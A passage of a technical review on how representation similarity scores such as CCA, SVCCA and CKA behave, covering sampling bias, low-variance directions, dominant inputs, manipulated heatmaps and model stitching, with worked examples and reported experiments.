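Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 photographs through a layer of 2,048 neurons. If the trained layer's activations have full rank, CCA cannot distinguish them from a table of random numbers of the same size. The two get the same score against any other layer and a perfect score against each other. (Centring the data lowers the maximum rank from 1,000 to 999, but the result is the same.) Using more inputs would help, but some convolutional layers have more neurons than the whole training set has examples. SVCCA avoids the problem only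 to the extent that its filter keeps far fewer directions than there are inputs.

The theorem does not apply to CKA, but the small-sample inflation of standard CKA grows as layers get wider. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA gave inflated scores when columns far outnumbered rows, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity at any width. For two unrelated layers of p random neurons each, measured on n inputs, standard CKA is about p ÷ (p + n), so 9,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs give a score of 0.9.

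### Directions with little variance

Because CKA weights components by their variance, it barely responds to changes in the smallest ones. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a representation. If λₖ is the variance along that component, the CKA between the original and the altered version is

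CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ²

Their result for a close relative of Procrustes distance implies that, for rescaled representations,

d² ≈ 2λₖ ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ

When noise replaces part of a representation, CKA falls with the square of the lost variance, while the squared Procrustes distance grows in proportion to it. If one component holds 95% of the variance and another holds 5%, replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.997, but raises the squared Procrustes distance from 0 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 2.

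Many small components can together hold most of the variance and still hardly affect CKA. Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 100 and a thousand with a variance of 1 each, so that the small components hold 91% of the variance. If a second layer shares the large component but its small components are unrelated to those of the first, the CKA is still 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or 0.91. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.82, close to its maximum.

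Cloos and colleagues also found this weakness by gradually adjusting random noise to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the artificial data reached a CKA near 1, it encoded which of the two the monkey was attending to less well than the recordings did. When they optimised two scores together, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* proves that high CKA implies high Procrustes similarity, but this guarantee must therefore be loose when many small components share the variance.

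SVCCA's filter can remove many directions. In one recording of 727 neurons that Cloos and colleagues used, the first 448 components held 99% of the variance, so SVCCA's usual cut-off would discard the other 279. A change confined to those 279 directions would not affect the score, as long as they stayed below the cut-off.

### Why small variance does not mean small use

The scores don't account for the weight by which the next layer multiplies each direction. A direction's effect on that layer depends on its spread times its weight, so a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 100 has as much influence as one with a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 1.

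Trained networks rely on directions that explain little of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even on new data. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the answer to the hard one explained only about 5%.

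When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance. Pushing the activations along the direction that encoded the hard feature reversed the network's answer to the hard question on every input without affecting its answer to the easy one. Reversing the easy answers took a larger push. The output layer was evidently amplifying the hard feature's weak signal. If each feature lay along a single component, replacing the hard feature with noise would lower CKA by less than 0.01.

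*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines a trained network that controls where an agent stops. The network's sixth principal component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but holding that component fixed reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%.

Features that are harder to learn sometimes have more variance than easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that some residual image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With some training methods, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also slightly reversed the usual bias toward easier features. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to importance, and an analyst could not fix this by assuming that features with less variance matter more.

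Ignoring variance doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, many directions are noise. Their small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. CCA gives each of those dimensions as much weight as the two that matter.

### Testing the scores against differences that matter

Ding and colleagues tested how well the scores handle this trade-off. They wanted a score to respond to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and to respond little to changes that do not (specificity). They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and several versions of CCA. Among the CCA versions, PWCCA did best.

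One test of specificity used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. The two models should have learned similar things, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed this test because it gave a larger distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA correctly showed layer 7 of the other model as closer than layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance did this only when the layers compared within the same model were at least four or five apart.

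The gap was even larger when Kornblith and colleagues matched layers between separately trained copies of a small convolutional network. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and PWCCA only 11.1%. PWCCA did much better in the translation transformers, where it was right 87% to 96% of the time, depending on where in the module they measured, compared with 74% to 96% for linear CKA.

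For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from one layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds. At each step, they trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. Before any deletion, the probe on BERT's last layer was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

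| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 components, and CKA detected the change only after about 745 were deleted. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Deleting even the smallest 55% of components changed the probe's accuracy by five percentage points, so they were not all noise. But the thresholds depend on the choice of baseline, and a probe does not show what BERT itself uses.

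*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and got a similar result. Averaged over the first and last layers, the threshold was 99% for CKA and 90.25% for the paper's own measure, which compares distances between inputs. The paper treats insensitivity to low-variance components as desirable, which is reasonable only if those components do not matter to the task.

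### How well the scores track behaviour

Ding and colleagues then built a broader benchmark. They collected representations that varied in, for example, seed or depth, and measured a behaviour for each, such as probe accuracy. They took the best-performing representation as a reference and computed every other representation's distance from it, both in behaviour and by each similarity measure. A measure's benchmark score is the rank correlation between its distances and the behavioural distances, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

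| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Probe for whether a text answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
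| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet seed and layer | Probe on a different set of photographs | 0.49 | 0.51 | n/a |
| ResNet seed | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | n/a |

CKA did best at tracking differences between layers and worst at tracking deleted components, as the simpler tests had suggested. Procrustes distance always performed close to the best measure, but no measure did well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. PWCCA has no results for the ResNets because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs.

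Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds reflected real differences in behaviour. The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences best, even though it compared only representations of ordinary sentences. Its advantage over CKA was greatest in the last layer, where its correlation was 0.57 and CKA's was 0.19. In layer 7, PWCCA and CKA were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.66.

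CKA has done better in later benchmarks where the task is to sort whole networks into groups, a task that Klabunde and colleagues also use in parts of ReSi. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 image models from families that differed in architecture or training method. They measured the gap between the average similarity within families and the average between families, in units of the typical spread of the scores. The gap was 3.91 for linear CKA and 3.95 for the best single measure. Combining several measures separated the families even more sharply. These results are compatible with the deletion tests, because a few large components may be enough to identify a network's family even if a particular behaviour depends on a small one.

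## What can move the scores while the network's behaviour stays the same?

A similarity score can also change sharply while the network behaves exactly as before. Take the layer X = (10s, 10t) from the four-input example and add a third neuron that outputs 100 when s and t are equal and 0 when they differ. If the next layer gives this neuron a weight of zero, the network's outputs do not change. But the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.06, and the squared Procrustes distance after rescaling is 1.46 out of a possible 2. SVCCA is still 1, but if the neuron outputs 300 instead of 100, it accounts for more than 99% of the variance, so SVCCA's filter removes s and t and the score drops to 0.

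### Moving some of the inputs

The third neuron moves two of the four points a long way in a direction that the next layer ignores. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how far shifts of this kind can lower linear CKA. Start with a centred representation X and leave one group of inputs, S, where it is. Move all the other points by the same distance c in the same direction, and compare the result with the original. As c grows, the CKA between the two approaches

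limit = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² ÷ mean of ‖x‖²] × √D

Here ρ is the share of the inputs that belong to S. The second factor divides the squared distance of S's average from the centre by the average squared distance of all the points. D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many components the representation effectively uses:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ²

D is 10 when ten components have equal variance, and close to 1 when a single component has nearly all the variance.

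When c is very large, the altered copy has one dominant component, which records only whether an input moved. CKA then depends on how well the original layer already separated the same two groups. In the square formed by X, the average squared distance from the centre is 200 and D is 2, which gives these limits:

| Inputs left in place | ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) | ‖mean of S‖² | Limit of CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
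| Two corners on the same side | 1 | 100 | 0.71 |
| One corner | 1/3 | 200 | 0.47 |
| Two opposite corners | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Opposite corners give a limit of 0 because the average of each opposite pair lies at the centre. The √D factor raises the limit for representations that spread over many components, although in trained networks D is usually far smaller than the number of neurons. Davari and colleagues expect the second factor to be small too, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That argument is weak because shrinking every activation equally leaves the ratio unchanged.

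The theorem also covers a single outlier. If one input moves relative to all the others, the first factor is 1 ÷ (n − 1). With 10,000 inputs, a D of 100 and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, the limit is 0.001, even though the two representations match perfectly on the other 9,999 inputs. The outlier does have to move a long way, because its shift adds a variance of only about c² ÷ n. Among 10,000 inputs, it must move 100 times the standard deviation of the largest component to match that component's variance.

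A shift can also lower CKA without making the inputs harder to classify. Suppose a linear classifier separates S from the other inputs, and the others move parallel to its boundary. Each point keeps its distance from the boundary, so the classifier still separates them by the same margin, but CKA still falls to the theorem's limit. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the last layer before the output, they found linear boundaries between the classes and moved one class without crossing them. The CKA with the original fell quickly to about 0, while one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

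One artificial test used 10,000 points from a cube with sides of 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. The second cube was then moved in a random direction. CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, even though every point kept its position relative to the others in its own cube and the cubes stayed separate. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. By the same mathematics, CKA falls below 0.2 at a shift of about 11, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2, except when the kernel was very narrow.

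### Retraining a network to show a chosen pattern

Researchers often display the CKA between every pair of layers as a heatmap. Davari and colleagues tested whether they could give a network almost any heatmap without harming its performance. They retrained a small CIFAR-10 classifier to minimise the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the original network's outputs and one for departing from a target heatmap. They lowered the weight on the second penalty whenever accuracy dropped too far and raised it otherwise.

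| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also used pictures as targets, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The linear CKA heatmaps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%. They then took versions of a larger residual network that were two to five times the normal width and made them produce the heatmap of the normal-width version. Accuracy was between 93.7% and 93.9% before the change and between 93.2% and 94.1% after it.

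The network with similar first and last layers is the most relevant to claims about redundancy. It classifies almost as well as a network whose heatmap suggests steady change, although its own heatmap might lead a reader to conclude that the layers in between do little. When Davari and colleagues examined the network in which all layers had become similar, they found that training had pushed a set of images from a single class far away from the rest. The penalties did not specify this shift, but it is the kind that their theorem describes.

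These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem in one respect, because retraining changes the weights, and two networks with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree about individual images. The experiments therefore show that networks with similar performance can have very different heatmaps, whereas the shifts change the score without changing the classifier. The researchers also had to optimise for the different heatmaps. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications. They urge particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet, which is also a concern for auditors.

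### A few inputs that create large blocks of similarity

Inputs that produce extreme activations in both of two layers raise the CKA between them, while inputs that do so in only one layer lower it. Suppose two layers each have ten components with a variance of 1 and share none of them, so their CKA is about 0. If 100 of 10,000 images produce an extra activation of 30 along one direction in each layer, they add a shared component with a variance of 8.9 and raise the CKA to 0.89.

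Something similar happens in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2020 that the CKA heatmaps of very wide or deep image classifiers contain large blocks, which are long runs of consecutive layers that are highly similar to one another. In the layers of a block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and removing that component nearly eliminated the block. Each layer still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input.

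In a follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced that component to a small set of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The dominant images in a given network looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs had, while a plain white one did not.

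Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed CKA without the dominant images, leaving the networks and their weights unchanged. Removing the top 10% of these images made the blocks disappear in all three networks, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. A block is therefore poor evidence that its layers are interchangeable, because it depends on how they treat a few images with plain backgrounds. The layers are much less alike on most images.

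Networks can also perform well without the blocks. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component of a layer held more than 20% of its variance, and the blocks disappeared while accuracy did not fall. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as one would expect if background colour causes them. These results come from large networks trained on fairly small image datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether they apply to language models trained on much larger and more varied data.

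### Agreement by chance

The number of inputs can change a score too, even if the network and the kind of input stay the same. The neuron-by-neuron form of standard CKA shows why two unrelated layers of p random neurons get a positive score. Scale every neuron to a variance of 1. Over n inputs, two unrelated neurons have a squared correlation of about 1/n by chance. There are p² pairs with one neuron from each layer, which contribute p²/n to the numerator. The denominator compares each layer with itself. It contains the same chance agreement, plus p for the perfect correlation of each neuron with itself. So

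CKA ≈ (p²/n) ÷ (p + p²/n) = p ÷ (n + p)

The number of inputs can change the CKA score even when the layers stay the same. For two unrelated layers with 1,000 neurons each, the score is 0.91 on 100 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000.

Real layers are less extreme, because their neurons are correlated with one another. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score when one randomly shuffles the inputs of one layer, so that each row of X meets the wrong row of Y:

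chance level = √(D₁ × D₂) ÷ (n − 1)

Two layers that each have a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) of 20 on 1,000 inputs would have a CKA of only about 0.02 by chance, however many neurons they have. But the chance level can differ between layers of the same network, so part of a trend in CKA across layers may reflect a trend in effective dimension.

The unbiased estimator removes this baseline. It replaces each HSIC in the CKA formula with

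HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) ÷ ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × 1ᵀK̃L̃1 ÷ (n − 2)] ÷ (n(n − 3))

where K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The first term adds up the agreement over pairs of different inputs. The other two do the work of centring without ever comparing an input with itself. The resulting score can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over shuffled inputs is exactly zero and that its typical distance from zero is √(2 ÷ (n(n − 3))), or 0.014 for 100 inputs.

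*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows the difference this makes when comparing image classifiers with brain scans of people who looked at the same 720 pictures. In one test, the data were shuffled so that the classifier's activations for each picture were paired with the brain's response to a different picture. Standard CKA fell only slightly, and for some brain regions hardly at all, while the unbiased version fell to about zero. With the pictures in the right order, only the unbiased version reproduced the known pattern, in which early visual areas of the brain best match early layers of the network.

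The unbiased estimator doesn't correct the opposite error, which comes from sampling only some of a layer's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that if one records q₁ and q₂ neurons from two larger populations, the expected score is roughly

true CKA ÷ √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁) × (1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂))

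Two populations with identical geometry and a participation ratio of 300 would have a CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1 if one sampled 200 neurons from each. The error comes from CKA's denominator, which compares each sample of neurons with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself, just as the older estimator leaves out the terms that pair an input with itself.

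Sampling only some of the neurons can reverse a ranking. In a simulation by Kang and colleagues, one model truly resembled a brain more than another did, but mainly along smaller components. With only 30 sampled neurons, those components became too noisy to match, and the other model scored higher on SVCCA. The researchers' correction recovers only the largest components. The same problem could arise with artificial networks if an analyst keeps a random subset of neurons to save memory.

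### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because both preserve similarities already present in their inputs. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, almost any early layer will represent them similarly, whatever it has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. The random pair had a CKA score of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The example used only 20 images, so chance agreement may also have inflated both scores.

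Davari and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared a network that had learned the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers of the first network had fairly similar representations to those of the other two according to CKA, although their filters looked completely different.

To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a third similarity matrix, K⁰, from the raw inputs. They subtract the best-fitting multiple of K⁰ from each layer's matrix, adjust the results so that they are valid kernels, and then compute CKA on them. In their example, the score dropped to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair, so the related pair scored higher, as expected.

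In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than random networks. With standard CKA, either none or 28% of the pairs did so in the fourth of eight blocks of layers, depending on how the random networks were made. With the corrected score, all of them did in that block, but at most 4% did from the fifth block on. The deeper layers may really have differed, since the networks had learned different classes, or the correction may fail there because it assumes that a layer's similarities depend linearly on those of the inputs.

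Input similarity is a distraction when the question is whether two networks learned the same features. But subtracting it would remove relevant evidence about whether a layer changed its input, since that depends on how much of the input's structure survives.

### Which faults can an analyst repair?

Chance agreement is the easiest to deal with. Using more inputs reduces it, and the unbiased estimator removes it from CKA. For scores without such an estimator, including SVCCA and PWCCA, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a general method. One shuffles the inputs of one layer a few hundred times, recomputes the score each time, and takes a high threshold τ, such as the 95th percentile of the results. The calibrated score is

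(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

When CKA is rescaled so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, an observed CKA of 0.93 with a threshold of 0.91 becomes 0.22. Shuffling the inputs to set the threshold assumes that they are interchangeable when the layers are unrelated. Tokens from the same passage are not interchangeable, so an analyst would need to restrict the shuffling to preserve such groups.

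Reporting only the highest score from comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another also inflates the result, because deeper networks get more chances at a high score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore recomputes the maximum after each shuffle. With this correction, the correlation between the capability of language models and their highest CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But Shi and colleagues found that the correction can distort a trend, because the threshold set by the shuffled data tends to follow the layers with the largest effective dimension, even if the best match occurs elsewhere. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when the comparison used a middle or final layer. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the inflation from searching,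 and unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers.

Dominant inputs are easy to detect but harder to correct for. An analyst can rank the inputs by their values on the first principal component, remove the top 1% or 10%, and see whether the score changes. Pictures with blue backgrounds are genuine inputs that the network may handle differently from others, so neither the score with them nor the score without them is the correct one. Reporting both at least shows how much the score depends on those inputs. Training methods that prevent blocks can't fix the scores of an existing model, because they produce a different model.

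Better statistics cannot remove the scores' sensitivity to harmless shifts. Davari and colleagues already used the unbiased estimator in their retraining experiments, so sampling error does not explain their heatmaps. As with small components, the problem is that a score depends only on X and Y, not on the next layer's weights. Adding the third neuron is harmless if the next layer gives it a weight of zero, but could change the output greatly if that weight is very large. Any score would be the same in both cases. A score designed to ignore such shifts would also miss them when they matter. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to examine the next layer's weights or change the activations and observe the output.

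## Does a high score mean that two layers or networks do the same thing?

Researchers have used SVCCA and CKA to reach several conclusions that other evidence supports, even though a similarity score leaves out the next layer's weights. Most of these conclusions are about when layers learn and which layers correspond. However, both theory and experiments show that layers with a high similarity score need not compute the same thing.

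### What the scores have helped to establish

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study the order in which layers finish learning. They saved copies of a plain and a residual CIFAR-10 classifier during training, and compared every layer of each copy with every layer of the same network after training. Layers near the input generally reached their final representations first, although the very last layers did not follow this order.

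If an early layer has finished learning, training it further should be unnecessary. Raghu and colleagues tested this by freezing layers one after another, so that layer 3 of 10, for example, stopped changing after 30% of the training time. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images appeared to improve. The experiment is stronger evidence than the scores alone because they changed the training and measured the result. But they froze the layers at evenly spaced times, so the experiment's success doesn't confirm exactly when each layer finished learning.

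Some patterns in the same heatmaps have little to do with learning. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron, were almost perfectly similar to the layers before them because CCA ignores rescaling. The residual network's heatmap had stripes because its residual connections carry earlier representations forward.

Kornblith and colleagues tested how well each score finds a layer's counterpart in another network. They used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network and counted a match as correct if the highest-scoring layer was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11%. Their translation transformers each had a total of 12 attention and MLP modules, so guessing would be right 8% of the time.

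| Score | Correct matches, convolutional network | Correct matches, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% | 85–95% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% or 15.1% | 76–91% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

The figures for CCA and SVCCA are paired because one comes from averaging the correlations and the other from averaging their squares. The transformer ranges cover both ways of averaging and four places in each module where activations can be recorded.

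In the convolutional network, PWCCA did no better than guessing. One version of CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently picked the wrong layers. Layer size may be part of the reason. The first layer has 16,384 neurons, counting every filter at every position, while the last layer before the output has 64. The transformer modules are all equally wide, and the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of neurons in a module. CCA's failure on the convolutional network therefore does not mean that it fails everywhere.

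CKA passes the test whenever the true counterpart scores higher than the other eight layers, whether its score is 0.9 or 0.3, so the 99.3% pass rate does not show that corresponding layers get high scores. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth correspond. This is plausible for copies of one design, but the test does not show it.

In the over-deep network from the same study, both CKA and linear probes indicated that the later layers refined nothing. That network had 66 layers and was 91.3% accurate, while plain networks of 10, 18 and 34 layers reached 93.9%, 94.8% and 93.7%. The evidence that a good classifier doesn't need so many layers comes from these shallower networks, so it can help in choosing which network to train but doesn't show which layers could be cut from a trained one.

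Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The early layers of the two sets of trained networks were much more similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. So two networks can have similar early representations even when they sort images into different classes.

### The same function with different representations, and the reverse

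The layers (10s, 10t) and (10s, t) from the four-input example have a CKA of only 0.71, but a network that must output s and t can use either one, with different outgoing weights for each.

If two networks both have the hidden layer (10s, 10t), the CKA between those layers is exactly 1. But one network can add the two neurons and divide by ten to output s + t, while the other subtracts the second neuron from the first and divides by ten to output s − t. Their outputs then differ on all four inputs.

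Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how independently representation and function can vary in a linear network with one hidden layer. An input x, written as a row of numbers, produces the hidden activations h = xW₁ and the output hW₂. Let H be the hidden representation of all the training inputs. As before, if an invertible matrix A transforms the hidden layer, W₂ can undo the change, so the output stays the same. But the matrix of similarities between inputs changes from HHᵀ to HAAᵀHᵀ, which CKA can usually detect unless A is a rotation.

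The hidden layer can also contain irrelevant features of the input, provided that W₂ cancels them out. The network can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data without changing the training error. Braun and colleagues sort all the weights that achieve the lowest possible training error into four overlapping types, according to what else the weights minimise.

| Type of solution | Quantity it minimises besides the error | Freedom left in the hidden representation |
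|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost any arrangement of the inputs |
| Least-squares | ‖W₁W₂‖² | Almost any arrangement of the inputs |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotations and reflections only |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotations and reflections only |

To show how much freedom the first two types have, Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy of categories such as plants and animals. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden activations of the 16 items formed a picture of an elephant.

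The minimum representation-norm solution leaves no such freedom, for a reason that takes only a few steps. Write the outputs that the network must produce as F = HW₂. If we multiply a hidden direction by a factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, F doesn't change, but the sum ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² does. The sum is smallest when the two parts balance in every direction, which means

HᵀH = W₂W₂ᵀ

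H and W₂ must then have the same singular values. Let F = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the outputs. The only way to divide F into two balanced factors is

H = UΣ^(1/2)Rᵀ and W₂ = RΣ^(1/2)Vᵀ

where R is an arbitrary rotation or reflection into the hidden space. When we compute the similarities between inputs, R cancels:

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

U and Σ depend only on the outputs, so any two networks of this type that produce the same outputs have the same similarity matrix and a CKA of 1. Minimum weight-norm networks also have a unique similarity matrix, but theirs depends on the inputs as well as the outputs. Two networks of different types can therefore compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1.

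The formula also shows why a high score doesn't mean that two networks compute the same function, even in this favourable case. It contains U and Σ but not V, which determines the output each pattern goes to. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" in the training data, U and Σ stay the same. A network trained on the swapped labels would therefore have a CKA of 1 with the original, even though it would classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

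### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues then asked what could push a network toward the solutions that tie its representation to its task. Accuracy on new data does not, because it depends only on the product W₁W₂, which can be the same for many different hidden layers. Robustness to noisy inputs does not either, because noise with variance σ² in each input adds an expected error proportional to σ²‖W₁W₂‖², which also depends only on the product.

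Noise in the weights is different. If random errors E₁ and E₂ disturb the two sets of weights, the output becomes

x(W₁ + E₁)(W₂ + E₂) = xW₁W₂ + xE₁W₂ + hE₂ + xE₁E₂

The second term grows with the size of W₂, because the outgoing weights amplify errors in the first layer. The third grows with the hidden activations, because they multiply errors in the second layer. The last term has the same expected size for every solution. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is a constant plus a multiple of ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², which the minimum representation-norm solution minimises. The solutions most robust to noise in the weights therefore have a representation that the task determines.

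In the example with s and t, let the hidden layer be (αs, βt), with outgoing weights 1/α and 1/β. Over the four inputs, the sum to minimise is

4α² + 4β² + 1/α² + 1/β²

Its minimum is 8, when α and β are both 0.71 and the hidden layer is a square. If s stays ten times stronger than t, the minimum is about 40. A hidden layer that is a thin rectangle computes the same function as the square one but is more fragile.

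Braun and colleagues tested the practical consequences by letting the weights of small linear networks drift at random among equally good solutions. The similarity between two networks fluctuated unpredictably with least-squares solutions, even when both computed the same function throughout, but stayed constant when both had the same type of minimum-norm solution. A linear decoder that could initially recover the answer from a hidden layer soon failed as the weights drifted, although the network's output never changed.

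There is no equally complete theory for nonlinear networks, but experiments support the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They altered it until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They also made changes that preserve the network's function exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights or rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions. These networks were as accurate as the original, but they lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights.

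Ordinary training may provide some of this pressure toward small weights and activations. Networks that start from small weights tend to reach task-specific representations, and penalties on large weights favour low-norm solutions. This would help explain why CKA matches layers so well across separately trained copies. But those copies share a training method as well as a task, so the matching doesn't show that a network with an unknown training history would have the same kind of solution, and it might not.

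### Testing function by stitching networks together

Model stitching includes the later layers in the comparison. An experimenter joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a small connector and trains only the connector. If the combined network works about as well as B alone, then B's later layers can use A's representation.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) joins network A to network B with a connector that applies the same linear map at every position in the image. The connector can recombine A's neurons but cannot compute new nonlinear features. The paper compares two ways of finding the map. Direct matching chooses the map M that minimises ‖XM − Y‖², where X and Y are the two networks' representations, without using the output. Task-loss matching trains the connector through B's frozen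 layers so that the combined network gives the right answers or imitates B's.

Task-loss matching worked well between copies of the same network trained from different starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small residual image classifier, it kept nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst one, just after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but at several others accuracy collapsed even though a good connector existed. Direct matching reduces the total squared difference between representations, so it can neglect a low-variance direction that B's later layers need. Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the connector to a limited number of directions and found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much information it carried.

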